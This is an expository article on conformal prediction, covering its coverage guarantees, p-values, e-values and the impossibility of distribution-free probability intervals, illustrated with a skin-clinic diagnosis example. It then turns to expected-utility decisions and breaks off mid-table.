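# Conformal prediction and probability forecasts: finite-sample guarantees and decision-making

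## How conformal prediction works and what it guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of any predictive model into a set of possible answers. The user picks an error rate in advance, say 10%, and the sets miss the right answer no more often than that. The guarantee holds for small samples as well as large ones. It assumes, roughly, that the order of the cases carries no information, but it assumes nothing about the quality of the model.

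A skin clinic uses a model to classify photographs of skin as benign, eczema or melanoma. For a new patient, the model gives benign a probability of 0.78, eczema 0.17 and melanoma 0.05. Conformal prediction combines these probabilities with the records of 19 earlier patients and returns the set {benign, eczema} with a 90% guarantee. The guarantee is backed by a theorem, but the set leaves out melanoma and gives no probabilities for the other two diagnoses. The model's probabilities cover all three, but nothing so far shows that they are right. Much of the literature on conformal prediction and decisions is a debate over which of these outputs a decision-maker should want.

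A *probability forecast* assigns a probability to every possible outcome, with the probabilities summing to one. A forecast is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the outcome occurs in a fraction p. If the clinic's model is calibrated, one in twenty of the patients with "melanoma 0.05" has melanoma. An *expected-utility maximiser* assigns a utility to each combination of action and outcome, weights the utilities by the probabilities, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum. Such an agent can use a probability forecast directly, and can use it well if it is calibrated.

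In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) warn that a classifier's probabilities may be badly overfitted to the training data. They treat these probabilities only as a heuristic notion of uncertainty, which the conformal procedure converts into a rigorous one.

### The assumption about the data

Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain this with a bag of tiles. One person writes each observed value on a tile and puts the tiles in a bag. A second person sees the values but not their order. If the data are exchangeable, the second person should consider every order equally likely. If the tiles read 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, the chance that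 the last observation was a 4 is 2/5.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed archive of patients. Exchangeable data can be dependent. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10%, and someone picks one of them at random and tosses it twice. Two heads have probability 0.41 and so do two tails, while heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads have probability 0.09 each. The first toss is strong evidence about the second, but the tosses are exchangeable because swapping their order leaves these probabilities unchanged.

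This condition is weak by the standards of statistics. Shafer and Vovk compare it with the one required by R. A. Fisher's 1935 rule for predicting the next number in a series, which is that the numbers come from a normal distribution. They apply Fisher's rule to 19 counts that students produced in 1900 by drawing balls from an urn. The counts average 16.53, and the rule gives a 95% interval of 9.55 to 23.51 for the next count, which was 16. Conformal prediction gives intervals with the same kind of guarantee without assuming a normal distribution.

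Exchangeability is a weak condition, but it can fail. If the clinic buys a new camera after collecting its 19 records, or a hospital starts sending it the worst cases, the new patient is no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*, named for splitting the data into one part for training the model and another for setting the threshold.

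1. Train the model on one batch of cases, then freeze it.
2. Choose a *nonconformity score*, a number that grows as a candidate label fits a case worse. For a classifier a common choice is one minus the model's probability for that label.
3. Take n fresh labelled cases, the *calibration set*, and compute the score of each one's true label.
4. Choose an *error level* α, the share of misses to accept. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean "round up".
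5. For a new case, compute the score of every candidate label. The *prediction set* consists of the labels whose scores do not exceed the threshold.

(The word "calibration" has two uses in this field. A calibration set is a batch of data for fixing a threshold, and running a model through one does not make its probabilities calibrated.)

The clinic has n = 19 calibration patients, whose sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The model gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 98% for the patient with score 0.02, but only 5% for the patient with score 0.95.

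At α = 0.10 the rank is k = 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score, 0.85. The new patient's possible diagnoses score 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 for benign, 1 − 0.17 = 0.83 for eczema and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for melanoma. Only melanoma is over the threshold, so the set is {benign, eczema}. The set includes every diagnosis with a predicted probability of at least 15%.

The n + 1 in step 4 corrects for the size of the sample. With 20 calibration patients instead of 19, the plain 90% point of the scores would be the 18th of 20. A new patient's score falls at or below it with probability 18/21, about 86%, which is below the target. The corrected rank is ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = 19, which raises the probability to 19/21, a little over 90%.

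Changing α changes the set, always in the same direction: a stricter error level can only add diagnoses.

| Error level α | Rank k | Threshold | Set for the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 | none | benign, eczema, melanoma |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 | benign, eczema, melanoma |
| 0.10 | 18 | 0.85 | benign, eczema |
| 0.20 | 16 | 0.60 | benign |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0.20 | empty |

The top row shows how a small calibration set limits the method. The threshold should be the 20th smallest score, but there are only 19, so by convention it is infinite and the set includes every diagnosis. With n calibration scores, the method can't rule anything out at error levels below 1/(n + 1), which is 5% here. The empty set in the bottom row is valid, because a user who accepts misses half the time will sometimes get a set that is certain to miss.

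The same method works for predicting a number, such as the thickness of a lesion. The clinic could score each candidate value by its distance from the model's prediction. The set would then be an interval around the prediction, with the k-th smallest calibration error as its half-width. That interval has the same width for every patient, which is a problem when some lesions are harder to measure than others. One remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how noisy such cases are. Another is to have a model estimate low and high quantiles of the outcome, then use the calibration set to widen or narrow the interval between them. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method.

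### Conformal p-values

There is an equivalent route to the same set which attaches a number to each label. The *conformal p-value* of a candidate label is the share of scores, counting the new case itself, that are at least as bad as the candidate's:

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration scores ≥ the score of y) / (n + 1).

Benign has a score of 0.22, and nine calibration scores (0.25 up to 0.95) are at least as large, which gives (1 + 9)/20 = 0.50. Eczema has a score of 0.83, and only two calibration scores (0.85 and 0.95) are at least as large, which gives (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15. Melanoma has a score of 0.95, and only one calibration score, also 0.95, is at least as large, which gives (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10.

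The prediction set at level α consists of the labels with p-values strictly greater than α. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this rule always agrees with the threshold rule, and Shafer and Vovk use the same strict inequality. In the clinic example, melanoma's p-value is exactly 0.10, so the strict rule excludes it at α = 0.10. A clinic that kept labels with p-values equal to α would be using the 19th score, 0.95, as its threshold. Its set would include melanoma here, and its sets would cover the true diagnosis 95% of the time instead of the 90% it asked for.

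The p-value here is an ordinary p-value from hypothesis testing. The hypothesis is that the new patient, with the candidate diagnosis attached, is exchangeable with the 19 others. A small p-value means that the patient would look unusual among them if the diagnosis were right. The prediction set contains the diagnoses that the test does not reject.

The three p-values sum to 0.75, whereas the probabilities in a forecast must sum to one, so the p-values cannot replace the model's probabilities. Shafer and Vovk also define the *confidence* in a single predicted label as one minus the smallest error level at which the set contains only that label. Here the set contains only benign down to α = 0.15, and eczema enters below that, so the confidence in benign is 85%. The clinic therefore has a model probability of 0.78, a p-value of 0.50 and a confidence of 0.85 for the same diagnosis.

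### Why the set contains the truth

The 90% refers to *marginal coverage*, which means that the true label is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets and new cases. *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction* (Tibshirani, 2022) proves this in a few lines, using only ranks.

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case's true label, which is unknown at the time of prediction. The frozen model's training data included none of these n + 1 cases, and the same function computes every score. Since the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too.

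The set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, or equivalently, when fewer than k of those scores are strictly below Sₙ₊₁. Adding Sₙ₊₁ to the list doesn't change this count, because a score is not strictly below itself. The set therefore contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores.

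Now the new score is one member of an exchangeable list. If no two scores tie, it is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks, and it is among the k smallest with probability exactly k/(n + 1). Ties can only push this up, because a score that ties with the k-th smallest also gets in. So

P(true label in the set) ≥ k/(n + 1) = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

That is the lower bound. For the upper bound, assume no ties. Rounding up adds less than one to (1 − α)(n + 1), so the probability k/(n + 1) is below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Coverage lies between the two:

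1 − α ≤ P(true label in the set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

In the clinic example, the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20 scores (19 old and one new). The prediction set misses the true diagnosis only if the new score is one of the two largest, which has probability 2/20. Coverage is exactly 90% because 0.9 × 20 is a whole number and needs no rounding. At other error levels, coverage could exceed the target by up to five percentage points. With 500 calibration cases, roughly the number Angelopoulos and Bates have in mind for an image classifier, the excess is at most 0.2 percentage points.

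The upper bound can fail when scores tie. Angelopoulos and colleagues account for this by adding a term for the probability that the new score ties with another. Ties occur in classification, where a model may give the same probability to many cases. Breaking them with a small randomisation restores the bound. Angelopoulos and Bates remark that practitioners usually skip this step. Skipping it is safe because the lower bound holds without it.

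The proof also shows why the calibration cases must be ones the model wasn't trained on. Suppose the clinic saved data by computing the 19 scores on patients from the training batch. The model was fitted to those patients, so it tends to predict them better than new ones. The new patient's score would then tend to be the largest of the 20 more than 5% of the time. Tibshirani calls this the naive attempt and notes that its intervals will generally contain the true outcome too rarely.

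### Training on everything, and predicting in a stream

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training. *Full conformal prediction* avoids this. For each candidate diagnosis, the clinic would add the new patient to its records with that diagnosis, retrain the model on all n + 1 cases, compute every case's score under the retrained model, and keep the diagnosis if its p-value exceeds α. When the candidate is the true diagnosis, all n + 1 cases are genuine. As long as the training procedure does not depend on the order of the data, their scores are then exchangeable and the rank argument applies. The results for false candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage. The method takes much more computation, since the clinic would have to retrain the model three times for every patient. A numerical outcome has infinitely many candidate values, so it requires shortcuts. Angelopoulos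 and colleagues treat split conformal prediction as the special case in which the score does not depend on the enlarged dataset.

Shafer and Vovk present the full method for a stream of cases, where the true label of each case arrives before the next prediction and joins the data. If scores never tie, the guarantee is stronger in this setting. Each miss still has probability at most α, but misses at successive steps are also independent, even though every prediction reuses all the earlier data. This is because the p-value at step t depends on the order of the first t cases, while later p-values do not depend on that order. By the law of large numbers, the share of misses therefore approaches α over a long stream. A clinic that compares every new patient with the same 19 records loses this independence, because one unlucky threshold would affect all its prediction sets.

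The approach began in this retrain-for-every-label form, but with support vectors in place of ranks. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013), a 1998 conference paper dated here by its later posting online, used support vector machines, which are classifiers whose boundary depends on a small subset of the data called the support vectors. To classify a new point as +1 or −1, the method fits the machine twice, once with each label. Suppose the new point is a support vector when labelled −1, and only 5% of all the points are support vectors. If −1 were correct, the new point would be no more likely than any other to be a support vector, so an event with a one in twenty chance would have occurred. The method therefore predicts +1 with 95% confidence. The paper compares the risk to a lottery in which such a prediction fails only if a £1 ticket wins £20.

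They tested the method on telling handwritten 2s from 7s in US postal data, with 800 training examples and 100 test examples. The algorithm that chose the label with the greatest confidence made 5 errors and left one case undecided, while an ordinary support vector machine made 1 error. In the end they kept the support vector machine's predictions and attached the confidence to them. The practice of using one tool to predict and another to measure how far to trust the prediction has lasted.

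The p-value version followed within about a year. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split method in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer gathered the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Statisticians took up the subject in the 2010s. Tibshirani counts thousands of machine learning papers on it since 2020.

### What is random in the guarantee

Interpreting a probability statement requires knowing what varies. In the split method, the model, score function and error level are fixed before the calibration data arrive. The n calibration cases and the new case vary, along with their labels. The threshold depends on the calibration cases, so it varies too, as does the prediction set.

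So the 90% describes what would happen if we repeated the whole procedure many times with different patients. Each time, we would draw 19 calibration patients and one new patient, compute the threshold, form the new patient's set, and check whether it contains the true diagnosis. It would in at least 90% of the repetitions.

The real clinic calibrates once and then keeps its threshold of 0.85, so its long-run coverage is a fixed number that may be above or below 90%. Coverage can be much lower than average for some patients, such as those with melanoma. The theorem also does not guarantee a 90% probability that this particular patient has a benign lesion or eczema.

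The guarantee also fails if the clinic uses the calibration patients to choose its model. Suppose it tries two models on the 19 calibration patients and builds its sets from whichever does better on them. Those patients have then helped to choose the score and the new patient has not, so the 20 scores are no longer exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues set this failure as an exercise for the reader to explain. The clinic can avoid it by choosing the model on other data first.

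### A poor model keeps the guarantee and pays in size

The proof does not use the model's accuracy. A model that is always wrong still gives each patient a score, the scores are still exchangeable, and the coverage still holds. Bad scores do make the sets useless, which is how Angelopoulos and Bates answer sceptical readers who find the guarantee too good to be true.

Two bad models for the clinic show that prediction sets can meet the coverage guarantee without helping the doctor. The first gives every diagnosis a probability of one third, regardless of the photograph. Every score is then 2/3, the threshold is 2/3, and each patient's set contains all three diagnoses. Coverage is 100%, but the sets give the doctor no information. The upper bound on coverage does not apply here because all the scores are tied. The second model's scores are random noise, so each diagnosis, true or false, has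 an 18/20 chance of entering the set. The sets cover the true diagnosis exactly 90% of the time and contain an average of 2.7 of the three diagnoses, selected at random.

Simulations show the same for less extreme models. Tibshirani reports experiments from a 2018 study he worked on, with 200 observations of 2,000 variables and five prediction methods, from penalised linear regression to random forests. The data came from three set-ups, one with a nonlinear relationship and heavy-tailed noise. Coverage was almost exactly 90% whatever the method and its settings. The average interval length varied a good deal, and intervals were longer when prediction error was larger. Tibshirani attributes this to inefficient methods including values that rarely occur, which makes the intervals longer without reducing coverage.

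Shafer and Vovk therefore recommend securing validity under the weak assumption, then using any stronger beliefs available to make the sets small. Those beliefs may include a full Bayesian model with prior probabilities, which supplies the score. If the prior is wrong, the sets grow but their coverage doesn't change. For the same reason, a clinic choosing between two models learns little from checking that each one's sets cover 90% of patients, since both will. It should compare how many diagnoses the sets contain.

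## The case for guarantees without probabilities

Vovk, Gammerman, Shafer and the statisticians who followed them argue that conformal prediction gives the strongest guarantee a forecaster can offer without a model of the data. If patients are exchangeable, a clinic can guarantee that its prediction sets will miss the true diagnosis at a chosen rate, but that assumption alone does not guarantee that its probabilities are right.

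*Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (Vovk, 2025) links the method to the ideas of Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its axioms in 1933 and later supervised Vovk's doctorate. Kolmogorov also needed rules to connect the axioms with events in the world. One of them, Cournot's principle, is that one can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not happen on a single trial. Any assumption about data can therefore be tested by choosing in advance an event that would be improbable if the assumption were true, and rejecting the assumption if the event occurs.

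### A test for each diagnosis

Conformal prediction runs such a test once for every possible diagnosis, each time testing the hypothesis that the 20 completed records are exchangeable. Some authors state the hypothesis more simply, as "the new patient has melanoma". Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prefer to test exchangeability. This better fits the standard theory, in which a hypothesis is about the distribution that produced the data.

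The test compares the actual order of the records with every other possible order. If the records are exchangeable, all orders are equally likely, and each of the 20 records comes last in 1/20 of them. With melanoma filled in as the new patient's diagnosis, a record at least as odd as the new patient's comes last in 2/20 of the orders, so melanoma's p-value is 0.10.

So if the patient does have melanoma, the clinic has just seen an event that had a one in ten chance, which is different from the patient having a one in ten chance of melanoma. Vovk, Shafer and Nouretdinov, in *Self-calibrating Probability Forecasting*, concede that p-values are less direct than probabilities, that the two are easy to confuse, and that some statisticians object to any use of p-values.

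In the testing view, a prediction set can make two kinds of error. Leaving out the true diagnosis is a type I error, because the test has rejected a true hypothesis. Including a false diagnosis is a type II error, because the test has failed to reject a false one. Coverage limits type I errors, and a good score reduces type II errors.

### Credibility and confidence

A doctor who wants one diagnosis can take the one with the highest p-value, here benign. Its confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value, or 0.85. This is usually reported with its *credibility*, which is its own p-value of 0.50. *libconform v0.1.0* (Fassbender, 2019) implements this summary in software, with an option to return the second-highest p-value along with the best label. *Transductive Confidence Machines for Pattern Recognition*, by Proedrou, Nouretdinov and colleagues, presents an early version of the method,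 based on a rule similar to nearest neighbours, that also attached measures of reliability to each prediction.

Confidence measures how strongly the data count against the runner-up, and credibility measures how normal the patient looks under the best diagnosis. Confidence can mislead when it is reported without credibility. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the model gives benign 0.34 and the other two diagnoses 0.33 each. All three scores lie between 0.60 and 0.70, so three calibration scores (0.70, 0.85 and 0.95) exceed them and every p-value is 4/20 = 0.20. Confidence is then 0.80, close to the first patient's 0.85, even though the model gives the three diagnoses almost equal probabilities. Only the low credibility, 0.20, indicates a problem.

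Credibility is also a weak warning. With this score, it can never fall below 0.20 at this clinic, even for a photograph of a carpet, because one of the three diagnoses always gets a probability of at least a third. A score that measured the distance from earlier photographs could lower credibility to 0.05, the smallest p-value possible with 19 calibration patients.

### Choosing the error level after seeing the data

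The coverage theorem applies to a clinic that sets α = 0.15 beforehand and uses it for every patient. The 85% confidence does not guarantee 85% coverage, because the clinic derived that level from this patient's p-values. Bach (2025), in *Recent Advances in Conformal Prediction*, notes that standard conformal prediction requires users to fix both the error level and the number of cases in advance.

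Suppose the clinic receives a penalty of 1/α for every miss at a quoted level α, so that a miss counts more when the clinic claimed more certainty. With a fixed α, the clinic misses at most a fraction α of the time, so the average penalty per patient is at most 1. But if the quoted level always happened to equal the p-value of the true diagnosis, which is the smallest level at which the set leaves it out, every set would miss. With 19 calibration patients and no ties, this p-value is equally likely to be 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1, so the average penalty would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. With 999 calibration patients it would be about 7.5. The clinic could not do this deliberately because it does not know the true diagnosis, but a guarantee that holds for every way of choosing the level has to allow for it.

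*E-values* can provide a coverage guarantee. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It is like the payout on a £1 bet against the hypothesis at odds that do not favour the bettor. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a payout of £10 or more is at most one in ten, since otherwise the average payout would exceed £1. By the same reasoning, if each label's e-value measures evidence against that label being the true one, the set of labels with e-values below 1/α contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) starts from this result.

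A simple conformal e-value is the new patient's score divided by the average of all 20 scores, including the new one. If the patients are exchangeable, each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the new patient's. The 20 possible ratios average to 1, so the e-value's expected value is 1. Unlike a p-value, it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. *Aggregation in conformal e-classification* (Vovk, 2026) identifies the odds against a label as the best score in an idealised case with unlimited data. The model gives melanoma a probability of 0.05, so the odds against it are 0.95/0.05 = 19. The 19 calibration patients' odds add up to 32.7, so the average of all 20 is 2.58 and the e-value for melanoma is 7.35.

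| Diagnosis | Model probability | P-value | E-value | Smallest level at which the e-value excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.17 | none |
| Eczema | 0.17 | 0.15 | 2.60 | 0.38 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.10 | 7.35 | 0.14 |

E-values are less decisive than p-values here. At α = 0.10, the e-value cut-off is 10 and the e-value set keeps all three diagnoses, whereas the p-value set excludes melanoma. To narrow the set to benign alone, the clinic must accept an error level of 0.38 with e-values, compared with 0.15 with p-values.

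Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) expresses the validity of e-values as the requirement that the miss probabilities, integrated over all cut-offs, cannot exceed 1. If the sets missed exactly 10% of the time at a cut-off of 10, 5% at a cut-off of 20 and so on, the integral would be infinite. E-value sets must therefore miss less often than their stated level at most levels, which makes them larger.

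In return, the clinic may choose the level after seeing the data. Write α̃ for a level chosen in this way, and let "miss" be 1 if the set at that level leaves out the true label and 0 otherwise. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, prove that

average of (miss / α̃) ≤ 1.

A miss occurs only if the e-value of the true label is at least 1/α̃, so miss/α̃ is never larger than that e-value. The e-value's average is at most 1, so the average of miss/α̃ is also at most 1. If α̃ is a constant, this inequality is the ordinary coverage guarantee.

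If α̃ varies, the miss rate among patients quoted a given level can exceed that level. Suppose a clinic quotes 0.05 for 50 patients and 0.40 for another 50. Each miss counts as 1/α̃, which is 20 in the 0.05 group and 2.5 in the 0.40 group, and the expected total can be at most 100. Five misses in the 0.05 group would reach that limit, a miss rate of 10% among patients quoted 5%. The theorem allows this as long as the sets for the other 50 patients never miss.

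*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this freedom to fix the size of the set first. A doctor who can follow up only two diagnoses would drop melanoma for this patient, and the clinic would quote an error level of 0.14. The guarantee uses the average level, and one that uses the level quoted for a single patient needs further assumptions about how the levels vary. In *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, Koning and van Meer (2025) go further by reporting how strongly the data exclude each label, so the reader can choose any level afterwards. They note that the result is not a probability measure.

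In the split method, the prediction set depends on which patients happened to go into the calibration set. The clinic could reduce this dependence by repeating the split several times and combining the results. E-values also make this easier, because the average of several e-values is still an e-value, while the average of p-values need not be a p-value. Vovk notes that for methods that combine splits through p-values, the provable limit on the error rate can be about double the stated rate, although in practice errors usually stay near the stated rate.

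### Why probabilities cannot have the same guarantee

Suppose the clinic only wants to know whether a lesion is benign, and it never sees the same photograph twice. In the *coin world*, every photograph has a 0.7 probability of showing a benign lesion. In the *fixed world*, 70% of possible photographs always show benign lesions and the other 30% never do, with no pattern to which is which. In both worlds the clinic's records look like tosses of a coin that lands "benign" 70% of the time, so the clinic cannot learn from any amount of data which world it is in. But the right probability for the next patient is 0.7 in the coin world and either 0 or 1 in the fixed world.

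The two worlds have different probabilities, but the clinic would observe the same things in both. A prediction set is a claim about the diagnosis, which the clinic may eventually learn, and its 90% coverage holds in both worlds. The clinic never observes the probability that a forecast for one photograph is meant to estimate.

Suppose a method gives each patient an interval for the probability of a yes/no label, and the interval contains the true probability at least 90% of the time, averaged over patients, for every possible distribution of the data. Barber (2020) proves in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that if inputs never repeat, the interval must also contain the label itself, coded as 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time.

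In the fixed world the true probability is the label, so the interval contains the label at least 90% of the time. Averaged over the ways of assigning fixed labels to photographs, the clinic's data have the same distribution as in the coin world. The interval must therefore contain the label at least 90% of the time in the coin world too, even though the true probability there is 0.7.

This makes the intervals long. If every patient has the same true probability t, with t larger than α and at most one half, Barber's lower bound on the average length is 1 − α/(2t). For t above one half, 1 − t replaces t in the formula. At α = 0.10, the bound is 0.83 for a true probability of 0.7 and 0.90 for a true probability of 0.5. A clinic could achieve an average length of 0.90 without any data by announcing "between 0 and 1" to 90% of its patients and an empty interval to the rest. The formula is different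 for rare outcomes, but the intervals are still long. If every patient had a 0.05 probability of melanoma, their average length would be at least 0.25. None of these bounds depends on the number of records, so collecting more data cannot lower them. Barber also constructs a method whose average length approaches the bound if the label probabilities can be estimated accurately with enough data.

The idea is older than this theorem. Nouretdinov, Vovk and colleagues (2001) gave a related result in *Pattern Recognition and Density Estimation Under the General I.i.d. Assumption* and concluded that the problem requires additional assumptions. The 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer contains another version, which shows that an interval that is valid for every distribution can lie strictly between 0 and 1 at most a fraction α of the time. A method with this guarantee could therefore give an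 interval such as 2% to 9% for melanoma only occasionally. The second edition (2022) opens its part on probabilistic prediction with a chapter of such theorems, *Impossibility Results*, followed by two chapters of positive results.

A forecaster who gives a single probability cannot guarantee even calibration, which is a weaker requirement than giving the true probability for each photograph. A method is automatically calibrated if any evidence of miscalibration would also be evidence against independent draws from one distribution. Vovk and colleagues report that no method that outputs a single probability has this property on finite data, so they let the forecaster output several probabilities at once. Rescaling the clinic's p-values to sum to one would give them the form of a forecast without making them automatically calibrated. Tibshirani and colleagues prove, by a related argument,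 that no useful sets can have 90% coverage for every individual photograph.

All this depends on inputs never repeating. If the clinic used a form with ten yes/no questions, there would be only 1,024 possible inputs. With 1,000 patients spread evenly over them, about 490 pairs of patients would have identical forms. In the coin world, 42% of these pairs would have different diagnoses, and in the fixed world none would, so the clinic could easily tell the worlds apart. With 30 questions, there would be about a billion possible forms, and the chance of even one matching pair would be roughly one in 2,000. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) places the boundary at the square of the sample size. If inputs can take far more values than that, the intervals for probabilities cannot shrink to nothing.

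One objection is that the fixed world is unrealistic, because two photographs that differ by one pixel should not have unrelated diagnoses. If the clinic assumes that similar photographs have similar probabilities, it can estimate those probabilities by averaging over neighbours, and Barber accepts that classical methods then give valid intervals. But the estimates can improve very slowly as data are added. For functions of a standard degree of smoothness, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input features. With 20 features, halving the error takes about four million times as much data. The smoothness assumption may also be wrong, in which case the intervals may not be valid.

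Conformal prediction can use the same assumption without its guarantee depending on it. Vovk distinguishes a *hard* model, which must be true for the method to be valid, from a *soft* one, which only supplies the scores and so affects only the size of the sets.

Barber's paper also gives the best reason to be dissatisfied with this answer. If labels are noisy, with probabilities well away from 0 and 1, a set with guaranteed coverage will often have to include both labels, even if the forecaster knows the true distribution. In the coin world, a clinic that asked for 90% coverage would usually get the set {benign, not benign}. The set is valid, but the doctor learns nothing from it, while the true probability of 0.7 would be useful. Barber concludes that it would be better to estimate the probability, then proves that nobody can do so precisely without assumptions.

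### What another valid method could gain

Any method whose prediction sets are valid for all exchangeable data is itself a conformal method, so no method outside conformal prediction can make smaller sets with the same guarantee. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer have long had a version of this result, and Tibshirani and colleagues derive it from classical testing theory.

Any method that has 90% coverage for every exchangeable distribution gives the same sets as a conformal method with a suitable score. Shuffling 20 actual patient records at random makes them exchangeable, so the method can miss the last patient's diagnosis in at most 10% of the orders. Suppose the conformal score is 1 if the method misses and 0 if it does not. When the method misses, at most 10% of the orders have a score that high, so the p-value is at most 0.10 and the conformal set excludes the label. When it does not miss,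 every order has a score at least as high, so the p-value is 1 and the conformal set includes the label.

A method could do better only by assuming more. The natural stronger assumption, standard in machine learning, is that the patients are independent draws from one distribution. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, this is essentially equivalent to exchangeability for an infinite sequence of patients, but not for 20. For example, randomly shuffling 20 records that include exactly one melanoma produces an exchangeable sequence that always contains exactly one melanoma. With independent draws, the probability of exactly one melanoma among 20 patients is at most 0.38, whatever the melanoma rate.

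*Inductive randomness predictors* (Vovk, 2025) shows how to exploit the difference. Suppose the clinic decides in advance that a score above 0.96 is extreme. None of its 19 calibration patients has an extreme score, but a new patient scores 0.98 for melanoma. The conformal p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest possible with 19 calibration patients. Let q be the unknown chance that a patient has an extreme score. If the patients are independent, the chance that the new patient has an extreme score and the other 19 do not is q(1 − q)¹⁹, which is largest at q = 1/20 and never exceeds 0.019. The clinic can therefore use 0.019 as its p-value and exclude melanoma at an error level of 2%. With conformal p-values, it would need at least 49 calibration patients to do that.

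Every split conformal method is therefore *inadmissible*, meaning that some other valid method gives p-values that are never larger and sometimes smaller. Vovk thinks this standard term is too harsh because the improvement occurs only around a cut-off that the user picks arbitrarily. It is still unknown whether any of these alternatives is clearly more useful in practice.

The gain is also limited on average. Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman first proved that conformal prediction loses little under independence, but with unspecified constants. Vovk points out that a constant of 100 in their theory could mean a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in a p-value. His *Set and functional prediction* gives a newer version that uses e-values and has an explicit constant. For any method valid under independent draws, he constructs a conformal one, and the ratio between their e-values for false labels is on average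 at most e, about 2.72. The factor is 2.65 in the example of 20 records with exactly one melanoma. It approaches e as the number of records grows, so one step in his proof cannot have a smaller constant.

A separate question is whether independence is a sensible assumption. Leibniz objected in his letters to Jacob Bernoulli that causes, and therefore probabilities, do not stay constant. Vovk says he is unsure whether to start by assuming independent data and then relax that assumption, or to start elsewhere.

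If the clinic stays with conformal methods, it only has to choose the score, and probabilities matter for that choice. Tibshirani and colleagues show that, for any sample size, the smallest sets on average for a given distribution come from the conformal method that scores a label by one over its true conditional probability, with random tie-breaking. The comparison is among all methods with valid coverage for exchangeable data. For a numerical outcome such as lesion thickness, the probability density replaces the probability. If some lesions are harder to measure than others, the sets with the smallest average size cover the hard ones less often.

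The clinic's score, one minus the model's probability, puts labels in the same order as one over that probability, so it gives the same sets. It would be the best possible score if the model's probabilities were the true ones.

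## The case for probabilities: maximising expected utility

Barber remarked that a true probability of 0.7 would help a doctor more than a set containing both labels. Bayesian decision theorists and forecasters, who favour probabilities, start from the choice the doctor has to make. The harms of each treatment depend on the diagnosis, so the doctor needs a probability for each diagnosis to compare treatments. On this view, prediction sets and p-values discard the probabilities needed to make the choice.

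### The clinic's choice

Suppose the doctor can send the patient home, prescribe an eczema cream or refer them to a specialist. A *loss* is a utility with its sign reversed, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The last column gives each action's expected loss under the model's probabilities for the new patient, which are 0.78 for benign, 0.17 for eczema and 0.05 for melanoma.

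| Action | Loss if benign | Loss if eczema | Loss if melanoma | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 2 | 100 | 5.34 |
| Cream | 1 | 0 | 100 | 5.78 |
| Refer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

Sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.78 × 0 + 0.17 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.34, and melanoma accounts for 5 of that. Referral has a loss of 4 whatever the diagnosis, so the doctor should refer the patient, although the lesion is probably benign.

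With eczema held at 0.17, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 0.34 + 100m, where m is the probability of melanoma. Referral is therefore better once m exceeds 3.66%. (Cream is better than sending the patient home only when benign is less than twice as likely as eczema, which is not the case here.) If a long waiting list raised the loss for referral to 6, sending the patient home would be better under the same forecast. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this flexibility with a hypothetical company that supplies one skin model to many hospitals. The hospitals offer different treatments and weigh mistakes differently, but each can apply its own losses to the same forecast.

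The 90% prediction set, {benign, eczema}, leaves out the diagnosis responsible for nearly all of the loss. Its 15% cut-off comes from the calibration scores and the error level, and is unrelated to the 3.66% threshold at which the best action changes.

The p-values don't allow the calculation either. Take two patients for whom the model gives these probabilities:

| | Benign | Eczema | Melanoma | Expected loss of sending home | Best action |
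|---|---|---|---|---|---|
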